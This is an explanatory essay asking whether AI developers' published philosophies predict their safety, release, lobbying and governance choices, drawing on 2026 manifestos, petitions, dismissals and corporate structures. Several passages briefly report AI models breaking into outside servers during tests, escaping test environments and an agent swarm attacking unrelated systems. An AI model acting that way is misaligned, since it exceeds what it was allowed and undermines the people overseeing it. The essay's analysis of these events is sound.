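# Do AI companies' stated political philosophies predict their safety and deployment choices?

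## What the companies say they believe, and which conduct is compared with it

Frontier developers are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the most capable level. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind; Meta, which owns Facebook and WhatsApp; xAI, which Elon Musk founded and now runs under his rocket company SpaceX; Mistral in France; and DeepSeek in China. A company's stated philosophy consists of the beliefs its leaders publish in essays, open letters and policy papers about how dangerous AI is, who should control it, how openly companies should share it and how fast it should advance.

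Legislators deciding how far to trust voluntary safeguards, and forecasters who want to know whether a company will withhold a risky model, often have little evidence beforehand except these texts. People disagree about how far to trust them. Some observers think that leaders mean what they write and act on it. Others think the essays are written to win over customers, recruits and regulators. Still others accept that the leaders are sincere but doubt that it makes much difference, because a company that shows restraint alone falls behind its rivals. Choosing between these views requires comparing a company's stated philosophy with its conduct, which here means what outsiders can observe it doing.

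### The manifestos of July 2026

Between 14 and 28 July 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Anthropic and Meta each published a statement on AI policy. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* attributed the urgency to recent disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken into outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests, and to a Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, reaching frontier-level performance.

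Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a model. A developer that keeps its weights private sells access through its own servers, so it can monitor use, refuse requests and withdraw the model. A developer that releases open weights gives up those controls, because anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and modify it, for instance by training away its safeguards. Executives often call such models "open source", a term borrowed from software.

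Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published first, with *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He saw the danger in a commercial and geopolitical race that is moving faster than anyone's understanding of the technology. He proposed a US standards body, funded mostly by industry and overseen by the federal government, modeled on the authority through which US brokers regulate themselves. Developers would at first voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them to enter the US market. Hassabis added that the arrangement could be extended to include a coordinated slowdown.

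Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, told Axios that American companies should "absolutely" be free to use Chinese models (*Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic*, 2026). Later, on 24 July, he promoted Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), whose signatories included Meta and Mistral. They argued that a small number of closed models would leave critical technology in the hands of a few providers, each a single point of failure. They asked policymakers to widen access to computing power, invest in shared training resources and avoid premature restrictions on open models.

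Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered on 27 July in a post on Anthropic's website. His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build stronger models than the United States and use them for military superiority or repression, and he thought it didn't matter whether those models had open weights. He was less worried that people would misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models would have serious alignment problems (acting against their makers' intentions). He proposed keeping advanced chips out of China, cracking down on industrial-scale distillation (training one model on another's outputs), and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights.

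A day later Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, asked in the *Wall Street Journal* whether a few institutions or everyone would have superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human ability. According to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026), he called a balance of power the foundation of safety. He expected broad access to solve many problems, including cybersecurity, but left biological risks for governments and other institutions to address together.

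Amodei and the signatories of Huang's letter agree that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them. They disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more from wide access. The signatories think defenders do, because defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and because more people looking for flaws will find more of them. Amodei doubts that this holds in biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone weaponise a virus while a defence takes years to deliver. Zuckerberg also discussed biology in a longer essay of 10 August, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He observed that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely caused a significant problem, and he would rather control the physical materials and speed up cures. Amodei wants to settle the question by testing models before release, which in effect admits that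 there isn't yet enough evidence to answer it.

### What each developer professes

Amodei has written the most, and his position has moved toward stronger regulation. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) was about AI's benefits. Axios' *Shield your eyes* (2025) quotes his hopes for the defeat of most diseases and a renaissance of liberal democracy. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he turned to five classes of risk: AI systems that act on hostile aims of their own, misuse for destruction, misuse to seize power, economic disruption, and the destabilising side effects of rapid change. He rejected the view that disaster is inevitable and recommended limited rules until there was stronger evidence. By June he thought that evidence had arrived, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he asked for a regulator like the one that certifies aircraft, with the power to block a model's release.

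In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and called for slower growth in capabilities. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to its task. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still called a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. These positions rest on what he calls a "race to the top", in which a careful company at the front attracts recruits and customers, and its rivals copy its practices to win them back. He admits that leading the field also accelerates it.

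OpenAI's oldest statement is its Charter, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018. Its stated aim is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, should benefit all of humanity. It also warns that the late stages of AGI development could become a race without time for precautions. Sam Altman, the chief executive, has since put more weight on access. In *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 essay criticized in detail in *Thanks For the Memos*, he wrote that "the takeoff has started". In *Our principles* (April 2026), he promised to resist the concentration of power and to put general AI in as many hands as possible.

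Two months later, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) proposed both a personal AGI for everyone on Earth and an international organisation that could slow frontier development when needed. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is more pessimistic than Altman. In September he wrote in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

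Hassabis's July essay is the source used here for Google DeepMind's philosophy. He expects AGI within a few years, thinks people can solve the technical problems if they give themselves time, and recommends "cautious optimism" because even experts disagree about what will happen.

Meta's stated position on openness has shifted. In July 2025 Zuckerberg published a short letter on "personal superintelligence" that expressed reservations about releasing everything (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*). His August 2026 essay is warmer towards open models and much more combative. He argues that engineers could not perfect one benevolent superintelligence, however long they took, because people's values conflict. He wants many competing agents, each loyal to its user, to check one another. In his view, the most dangerous course is for a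 laboratory to train a powerful model and keep it to itself.

Musk's record is harder to reduce to a doctrine. When he co-founded OpenAI in 2015, he thought many AIs were probably better than a few. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months, and that July he announced xAI. In 2026 he shared Huang's letter on social media, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang leads charge for open source AI*. Mistral has released open weights since its first model in 2023, though it keeps some commercial models closed. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company would not close its models. Those statements are mainly about openness, so the table below covers only the four developers whose leaders have answered all four questions.

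| Developer | How grave is the danger? | Who should hold the technology? | What should the state do? | How fast should AI advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Catastrophe is possible and avoidable | Democracies ahead of autocracies, with checks on companies and states alike | Test the most capable models, block unsafe ones, restrict chip sales to China | More slowly, without a halt |
| OpenAI | Grave enough for "extreme caution" | As many people as possible | Evaluate the strongest models under a federal law; help build an international body | More slowly when safety requires it |
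| Google DeepMind | Serious, and very uncertain | Any developer whose models pass review, with benefits for everyone | Oversee a testing body that industry pays for | At a pace that a coordinated slowdown could lower |
| Meta | Real, and worst if power is concentrated | Everyone, through personal agents | Take early access to models without delaying their release | Fast enough to keep the American lead |

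All four companies accept some government review of models before public release, but they disagree about what should follow. Amodei would let the state block a release. Hassabis would eventually set a pass mark. In its June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) asked Congress to require evaluations by a federal centre. It also supported preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, once such a framework exists. Zuckerberg offers the government unfinished versions of new models so that officials can repair weak systems while the release goes ahead. Critics of the stricter schemes fear regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to serve its own interests. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) pointed out that the largest companies already have the lawyers and security teams for a complex certification process, and startups do not.

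The companies disagree more sharply about speed. Zuckerberg wrote that a policy delaying American releases by even a month could put the country's lead at risk, though he allowed for more time where that lead is comfortable. On the day his op-ed appeared, employees of several frontier developers published "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described it as a request for government help in building the tools for a slowdown, in case one becomes necessary. The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Altman told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped shape the text, and according to Axios he wants governments to make the decision.

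### Beliefs, positions and promises

These texts mix three kinds of statement that readers often confuse: beliefs about the world, policy positions on what governments or all companies together ought to do, and promises that commit the company itself to a future act. Amodei's September essay has all three. He believes that within six to twelve months a misaligned swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. His policy position is that governments should require every frontier developer to admit outside evaluators with access like that of employees. He promises that Anthropic will admit such evaluators now, whatever its rivals do.

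Beliefs are the hardest of these to check, because nobody can inspect what a chief executive really thinks and the same belief can support opposite acts. Thinking that AI might be catastrophic leads some people to decline to build it, but Amodei concluded that careful people should build it and lead. Pachocki writes that OpenAI directs its research towards AI that improves itself because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier, and in the next paragraph he doubts that speeding up is the right collective choice. Zuckerberg says he does not understand why anyone who expects AI to eliminate most jobs would rush to build it. His puzzlement is fair, but it does not prove insincerity, since a person can dread a race to build AI and still prefer to take part.

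Companies' policy positions are easier to trace, through testimony, draft bills and campaign money. But a company can ask for a rule that binds everyone and decline to follow it alone without contradicting itself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the difficulty: no laboratory can slow down alone without losing ground. Hassabis's essay consists almost entirely of proposals for shared rules. It sets out a detailed plan for what frontier laboratories should do but does not commit Google to anything if the plan fails. Google would therefore not be breaking a promise if it skipped the 30-day review the essay proposes.

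A promise is easier to check because it specifies who must act, what they must do, and sometimes when. An outsider can look for the act without guessing at motives. Anthropic's promise on evaluator access is easy to check because the evaluators can confirm or deny that they have it. In November, Amodei reported that the work had begun.

Other promises are much looser. In August Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would resume releasing "some open source models soon", which a single small model would satisfy. His promise to give Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases is firmer, because a board either has that power or lacks it. Pachocki said that OpenAI will withhold further scaling "as needed", but he named no condition that would require it to do so.

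OpenAI promises in its Charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" rival is close to reaching AGI first, it will give up the race and help that rival instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, but OpenAI would decide which projects count as safety-conscious and would work out the terms case by case. Altman's five principles of April 2026 do not repeat this commitment. They add a commitment to be transparent about when, how and why the company's operating principles change.

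### The conduct to set beside them

Safety commitments come first because they are the most detailed. A safety framework is a company's published rules for testing models for severe dangers and for the safeguards each level of danger requires. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework.

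In the basic design, the company names a dangerous ability, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for it. It tests new models against that threshold. If a model crosses it, the company must have specified safeguards in place against both misuse by customers and theft of the model's weights. Some frameworks have also included a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models if adequate safeguards are not ready.

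The companies write these rules themselves and can rewrite them, as several have. Amodei defends this flexibility, arguing from Anthropic's experience with the RSP that a rigid list can direct 95% of the compliance effort to requirements that matter very little, while missing some of the largest risks. Pachocki wants to turn the voluntary frameworks into mandatory standards enforced by auditors or public agencies. Both arguments can be right, but they conflict for anyone checking promises, because a company that may revise a rule when it learns something may also do so when the rule becomes inconvenient.

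Companies' stated beliefs also change, so a fair assessment compares each act with what the company said it believed at the time. Anthropic's 2024 releases, for example, cannot be counted as inconsistent with a call for slower progress that Amodei made in September 2026.

A company's releases show how it weighs access against caution. For each model, it decides whether to publish the weights, how long to test, who gets access first, and what to disclose in the system card, the document that reports the model's tests and safeguards at release. Meta's stated philosophy predicts open models and short delays, while Anthropic's predicts that it will sometimes hold a model back even when that puts it at a disadvantage.

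Lobbying covers the bills a company supports or opposes and the money it spends on elections, including through super PACs, which are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates. A company's lobbying record can confirm or contradict specific claims. For example, OpenAI has declared support for state safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, and Amodei has promised substantial financial backing for Anthropic's own legislative proposals.

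Amodei warns of mass surveillance and of autonomous weapons that would obey unlawful orders, and Altman has pledged to resist the consolidation of power in a few hands. Both positions can be tested directly against which armies, police forces and foreign states their companies serve, and on what terms.

Security is the least visible kind of conduct and perhaps the best indication of how dangerous a company thinks its models are. A company that thinks its weights could give a hostile government military superiority has reason to pay for protection against that government's spies, even if no customer would notice. A company that plans to publish a model's weights has much less to protect once they are public, though it still has reason to guard the models it keeps closed.

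## The view that professed beliefs guide conduct

People who take the companies at their word claim that knowing what a company's leaders believe about AI helps predict how it will act when safety requires extra money or time, even if the leaders don't always live up to their essays. For this to be true, something has to keep those beliefs influencing decisions when chief executives change their minds, leave, or come to answer to investors who never shared their views. The obvious candidates are the staff a company attracts and the legal structure its founders gave it, and Amodei adds competition as a less obvious one.

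### The race to the top

Amodei starts from the premise that the risk of someone misusing a model, or of its developer losing control of it, depends on how carefully the developer trains, tests and restrains it. He concludes that a careful company can lower the total risk by developing AI itself, provided that other companies adopt its practices.

In November Amodei described how he thinks responsible practices spread. Anthropic develops safety techniques and publishes them so that rivals can use them. It also publishes detailed analyses of risk, which help the public oversee the whole industry. Most importantly, it adopts practices that attract talented people. Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and that many joined because of a particular responsible practice. He asks candidates who accept to tell the companies they turned down which practice decided it.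 Once a few have done this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have the same effect.

Amodei thinks all of this works better if Anthropic is in the lead, though it still works to some extent if the company is behind. This part of the argument is the most open to abuse, because nearly anything that keeps Anthropic ahead can be justified as good for safety. The natural check is whether the company ever gives up an advantage. Amodei says that "at many points" it has given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission.

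Amodei listed sacrifices Anthropic had made in a public exchange in October with Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. They included support for SB 53, a California law on frontier AI safety, when regulation was politically risky. He also listed aggressive filters against biological misuse, the delayed release of a model called Mythos, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, the company's dispute with the Pentagon and the contribution of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

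Calvin had made his own list: Anthropic had signed deals for $500 billion of computing power, spent heavily on using AI to speed up AI research, dropped its RSP's unilateral commitments to slow or stop, and shared a draft federal bill that would preempt significant parts of state law. Amodei replied that the computing and research spending was ordinary business and predated his call for slower progress, and that the RSP had needed more flexibility. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled the bill better. Mowshowitz agrees that the choices on Amodei's list involved substantial sacrifice, but thinks other considerations compelled Anthropic to make several of them.

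Both lists can be accurate, and the idea of a race to the top more or less predicts both. A company that believes it must lead to get others to raise their standards will turn away some customers and hold back a model for a while, and it will also buy all the computing power it can. Amodei's stated philosophy therefore gives some indication of which sacrifices to expect from Anthropic, but much less reason to expect the company to give up its place at the front.

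Whether rivals copy Anthropic is harder to establish. After Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, recommended similar steps for the industry. OpenAI has also committed to embedding outside auditors. This fits his account but may have another explanation. In July, OpenAI's models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, which gave every developer a reason to invite auditors in regardless of Anthropic's example.

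Companies can copy weaker practices too. Calvin faults Anthropic for being the first to supplement its safety framework with a laxer "compliance framework". Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, reported in September that OpenAI had published a narrower companion to its Preparedness Framework in May 2026. OpenAI wrote that document to comply with SB 53 and European rules, so it might have written it even if Anthropic had not gone first.

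### Executives' values in other industries

Frontier developers are so few that it is hard to separate the influence of a leader's beliefs from the other differences between them. Management researchers have studied the question with far more companies. In 1984 Donald Hambrick and Phyllis Mason proposed upper-echelons theory, which holds that a company's decisions partly reflect the people at the top. *Out of character*, a later study of Fortune 500 firms, summarises the theory as the claim that chief executives' backgrounds, personalities and values fundamentally influence what their firms do.

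Chin, Hambrick and Treviño (2013), in *Political Ideologies of CEOs*, applied the theory to politics. They rated 249 chief executives on a scale from conservative to liberal, using the political donations each had made in the ten years before getting the job. They then compared the ratings with the firms' records on corporate social responsibility, meaning voluntary efforts to benefit groups and causes such as employees, communities and the environment. Firms under liberal chief executives made greater advances, and the association was stronger where the chief executive had more power.

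Their most relevant finding is that liberal chief executives' initiatives depended less than conservatives' on how well the firm had recently performed. Conservatives tended to cut back when times were poor, and in an extract published by Social Science Space (2013) the researchers call them "fair weather supporters". If that is right, some executives, but not all, keep acting on their values when doing so becomes expensive.

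Later work suggests the effect is more conditional. *The effects of political orientation on corporate social (ir)responsibility* (2019) covered 751 American chief executives over 3,136 firm-years and again found that liberal ones engaged in more socially responsible activity and less irresponsible activity. But their efforts fell by 18% when the president shared their politics, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How the White House affects corporate social responsibility*. Nara Jeong, one of the researchers, told the outlet that chief executives "may change their stance if the context changes". Other researchers have found no link between a chief executive's ideology and social responsibility.

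These researchers measured executives' ideology by their donations, not their statements. A donation costs money, and the future chief executives made theirs before they had the firm's reputation to protect. The studies therefore support the idea that values guide conduct, but they don't show whether a published essay reveals those values. For an AI leader, the closest equivalent to a donation record is what he did before he had a company to promote. Amodei says his work on AI risk began in 2016, well before he helped found Anthropic, and that early work is arguably better evidence of his sincerity than anything he has written as its chief executive.

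There is also a difference of scale. Social responsibility programmes rarely threaten a firm's main business, whereas holding back a frontier model might.

### Staff who joined for the mission

A founder's beliefs can keep shaping a company after the founder stops paying attention if many employees share them. *Red, blue, and purple firms*, a study of employees' political donations at Fortune 500 companies, found that the staff's leanings also predict advances in social responsibility. In a summary on a London School of Economics (LSE) blog, the researchers give equality for women and for gay and transgender employees as examples. The effect seemed stronger in firms that depend heavily on skilled people. Few firms depend on them more than frontier AI developers, whose rivals will hire a leading researcher at once.

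Employees have real power to leave, but their departures can gather believers at one company while leaving fewer at another. Fortune (2024) reported that by August 2024 about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left within a few months. Jan Leike, who had helped to lead the company's long-term safety work, said safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products" and moved to Anthropic. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's cofounders, also moved there. This looks very like the recruiting channel Amodei describes, but OpenAI lost people who might have objected to its later decisions.

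Anthropic has lost people over safety as well. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four prominent departures from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within a week in February, including that of Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the two companies cared more about beating each other than about safety. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reported that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that two current employees publicly agreed with him.

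Members of Congress then called for new rules, according to BNN Bloomberg's *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026), and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. A departing researcher can thus embarrass a company and give politicians a reason to act, but cannot make the company change course and has no say in its decisions after leaving.

### The petition

The July petition, "Pacing the Frontier", gives a rough measure of how far staff share their leaders' stated fears. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a count of signatures at each company, set against the number of employees listed on LinkedIn:

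| Company | Signatories | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The order is what one would expect if companies attract people who share their stated philosophy, but the figures are crude. The employee totals include sales and office staff, and the Google row combines people from inside and outside DeepMind. Organisers may also have recruited harder in some offices than in others. Even at Anthropic, nine in ten employees did not sign, and it is impossible to say how many of them disagreed and how many never got round to it.

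The petition is an even weaker test of whether staff can hold a company to its beliefs, because the signatories weren't opposing their employers. Amodei signed it, as did several of his cofounders and OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, and Mowshowitz quotes endorsements from both companies. The signatories addressed their request to the US government and asked nothing of their own management. Their stated reason was that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. By signing, more than a thousand insiders in effect said that their companies' good intentions are not enough.

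A copy of the list saved on launch day by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 entries, of which 267, nearly a quarter, are anonymous. This suggests that some signatories saw a risk in signing, even though the two employers with the most signatories supported the text.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

A harder case came in the autumn, when OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit AI evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to audit the incident. Wang managed programmes on the safety team.

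The two sides give very different accounts. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes a letter that the three published on 8 October. In it, they denied leaking concerns about whether OpenAI could monitor its new model, Astra, and denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They wrote that their dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak up, and that they feared OpenAI would use the affair to end or restrict METR's work. Korbak said OpenAI had told him orally, but never in writing, that it fired him for the way he communicated with METR. He added that talking to METR was his job. Wang said OpenAI had accused her of opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her access to the email for recruiting, and that its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove that access.

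OpenAI replied that an investigation had found clear violations of its rules on sensitive information, and told Forlini that there had been a pattern of misconduct. It did not publish the specifics. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes a company statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni believes the company fired the researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

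Outsiders can't settle this without the evidence that OpenAI is withholding. If the company's account is right, the dismissals are weak evidence about its beliefs, since any employer has to protect confidential information. If the researchers' account is right, OpenAI removed people for doing what its own commitments required. Wang had signed the July petition, but holding that opinion was evidently safe, since OpenAI's research leaders had signed it too.

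Either way, the episode shows a limit on employees' ability to hold a company to its word. They do so mainly by knowing what the company does and being willing to object, and both depend on their staying employed. OpenAI could dismiss three people who worked on its promises without showing anyone outside the company why. A better indication of OpenAI's intentions will be whether METR keeps its access and whether the promised embedded auditors arrive.

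### Structures that outlast a founder's mood

Legal structures are meant to work even when staff are afraid and leaders have changed their minds. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies with a public purpose written into their charters. Under Delaware law, their directors must balance that purpose against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people whom the company affects. This makes it hard for shareholders to sue a board for choosing safety over profit, but it doesn't oblige the board to make that choice. The public can't sue directors for failing to strike this balance, and among shareholders, only those with a sizeable stake can.

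Anthropic added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, announced in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and hold a special class of shares that lets them elect a growing number of directors, and eventually a majority. Through those directors they could bring about a change of chief executive, but they can't themselves order the company to withhold a particular model. The original design allowed a large enough supermajority of shareholders to change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

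OpenAI's structure gives its overseers more direct power over releases, partly because outsiders challenged the company's restructuring. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* reported that former employees and independent experts asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block it. The attorneys general allowed it only after securing 20 concessions, which Not For Private Gain sets out. The nonprofit foundation alone appoints the commercial company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. A committee of the foundation's board can require safeguards and stop a release. The settlement also required the company to adopt the Charter as its principles, including the promise to assist a careful rival.

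The committee has used these powers. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that it had twice formally requested delays to models. He said that its requests for more information had delayed other models, and that nobody at the company had resisted. His testimony is some of the best evidence that a mission written into law changes what a company does, although nobody has published when the delays happened or how long they lasted.

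Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can do much more as things stand. The committee's members are part-time, and the coalition found no public sign that they have their own staff. The foundation's directors are supposed to check the company's directors, but as of September all of them except Kolter sat on both boards. The agreements required a second foundation director without a seat on the company's board by late October. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the escapes from test environments that preceded the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation. The power to halt a release is also of limited use against models that cause damage during internal testing, unless someone tells the committee in time.

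### When investors and public shareholders arrive

Sceptics can accept all of this and still expect the beliefs to fade. Anthropic has filed a prospectus for a public share sale, and OpenAI reportedly plans one in 2027 or sooner. New shareholders will have invested for the returns. Growth also dilutes the founding culture, because later employees are less likely than early ones to have joined out of worry about AI.

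OpenAI's restructuring removed the cap on investors' profits that had been part of its original design. The company has also repeatedly broken up teams devoted to severe risks. The team behind its Preparedness Framework was the third to be split up, after those for "superalignment" and "AGI readiness", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. OpenAI disputes that account.

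Even the foundation has a financial interest in the company's success. Not For Private Gain puts the foundation's stake at close to $200 billion, which will fund its charitable work. A director who delays a profitable model for safety's sake may therefore also shrink the foundation's budget for curing diseases. The rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions does not remove this conflict, since the director could sincerely regard both safety and curing diseases as part of the mission.

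The defenders' best reply is that founders who expected pressure on their convictions wrote some of them into share classes and contracts beforehand. Anthropic's conduct is also some evidence for the view. It announced a delay in training its next model about a month after its prospectus became public, when it had strong reasons to appear to be moving quickly. The 2013 study of chief executives also suggests that money does not weaken everyone's values equally, and that a leader's values matter more when the leader has more power. By the same reasoning, a founder's values will matter less if the founder loses power to new shareholders, and more will depend on the terms of the share classes and contracts.

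The documents are incomplete on that point. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that, after a public listing, the foundation will keep its special voting shares and the safety committee will keep its contractual rights.

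## The view that professed beliefs are mostly positioning

People who regard stated philosophies as positioning start from overlaps between principle and self-interest. Anthropic's responsible practices, for example, attract worried researchers, but they also attract very good engineers, whom any company would want whether or not its founders feared AI. A manifesto also reaches several audiences that can reward its author. Recruits like to work for a cause, business customers prefer a supplier who seems careful, investors want to hear that the technology is enormously powerful, and lawmakers need someone to explain it to them. If these rewards are enough to explain what a chief executive writes, readers learn little from it that they couldn't have worked out from the company's business.

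But the audiences don't all want the same thing. In October 2025, Axios' *New AI battle* observed that Anthropic's work on regulation might help it recruit safety-minded researchers but wouldn't help it in Donald Trump's Washington. More than a year later, Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote that Amodei's proposals still met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. If Amodei is positioning his company, he is favoring some audiences over others.

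### The premises

The argument begins with how easy it is to profess a belief. An essay takes a few weeks to write, and its author faces no obvious penalty if he never believed it.

The next premise is that leaders' professed beliefs match what their companies sell. Anthropic keeps its weights private, and Amodei warns about the risks of open weights. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who trains or runs a model, and Huang wants as many people as possible to do so. A company behind the frontier can use free models to win users who would not pay for its second-best product, and Mistral and Meta signed Huang's letter. In *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, Scott (2026) extends this suspicion to both of July's open letters. He argues that the open-weights letter would embed AI throughout the economy, while "Pacing the Frontier" could make the few leading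 companies indispensable to writing the rules meant to restrain them.

Finally, the sceptics claim that when a company's market position changes, its leader's professed beliefs change too. Their argument depends mostly on this premise. Essays take little effort to publish, which removes one reason to trust them, but honest people publish them too. A leader's beliefs would also match the company's business if the beliefs came first and shaped the business. But a sincere belief about the world should change with evidence, and if it changes instead with the company's market share or its plans to sell stock, sincerity is a poor explanation.

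AI companies' stated views match their market positions less closely than they seem to. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) lists Google and OpenAI among the signatories of the open-weights letter, although both make their money from closed models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, notes that OpenAI signed late. A sceptic can also explain these signatures by self-interest, since signing has little downside and pleases software developers. But Anthropic refused to sign, although it could have had the same benefit with as little downside. If self-interest explains both OpenAI's signature and Anthropic's refusal, it would not have helped anyone predict either.

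Some evidence suggests that professed beliefs change with a company's position. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, reports that Amodei had predicted AI could eliminate half of white-collar jobs but has since described it as a multiplier of output. Altman changed his message similarly, and Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Meta has changed its stance on openness more than once, and Musk announced xAI four months after signing a letter that asked laboratories to pause.

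These cases are suggestive, but positions and evidence tend to change at the same time. By 2026 executives had also seen more of how offices use AI, which could have sincerely changed their forecasts about jobs. In September, as Anthropic's share sale approached, Amodei's warnings about catastrophe became much stronger. If the share sale explains his softer tone on jobs, it is unclear why it didn't also soften his tone on a takeover of the internet.

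### The charge of regulatory capture

The best-known accusation came from David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser. In October 2025, Jack Clark, an Anthropic cofounder, published an essay arguing that too many people were pretending AI could not threaten humanity. According to Axios, Sacks replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

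The strategy would work through compliance costs, which burden startups more than large companies. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this to letting the makers of new drugs design the approval process for generics, and make it so onerous that no generic reaches the market.

Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thinks "capture" is the wrong word because big business created these regulations and so has no need to capture them. People who favor regulation can share the suspicion. Writing from the left, Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no rules, but he doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design them.

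In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) defended Anthropic's support for SB 53, a California law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Amodei added that it would make no sense for Anthropic to harm startups, because tens of thousands of them buy its models.

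The argument resumed in August 2026, after the investor Gavin Baker appeared on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Kahn (2026) recounts the exchange in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* Baker said people he trusted had told him that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's head of communications called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks pointed out that Amodei himself had not addressed the claim directly, and repeated the charge of regulatory capture.

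In a long post on X, Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow the leading companies and give smaller ones an advantage. He said that SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Anthropic was ambivalent about, had also exempted smaller developers, and that Anthropic had objected because the threshold was too low. He wanted government testers to examine frontier models more rigorously than others, and he preferred a slowdown that would hold back only the very best models while challengers caught up. He also disputed that regulation is the cause of concentrated power. He argued that AI concentrates power anyway, because developers with more computing power can build better models, and that fair institutions can spread power much as courts protect people from mob justice.

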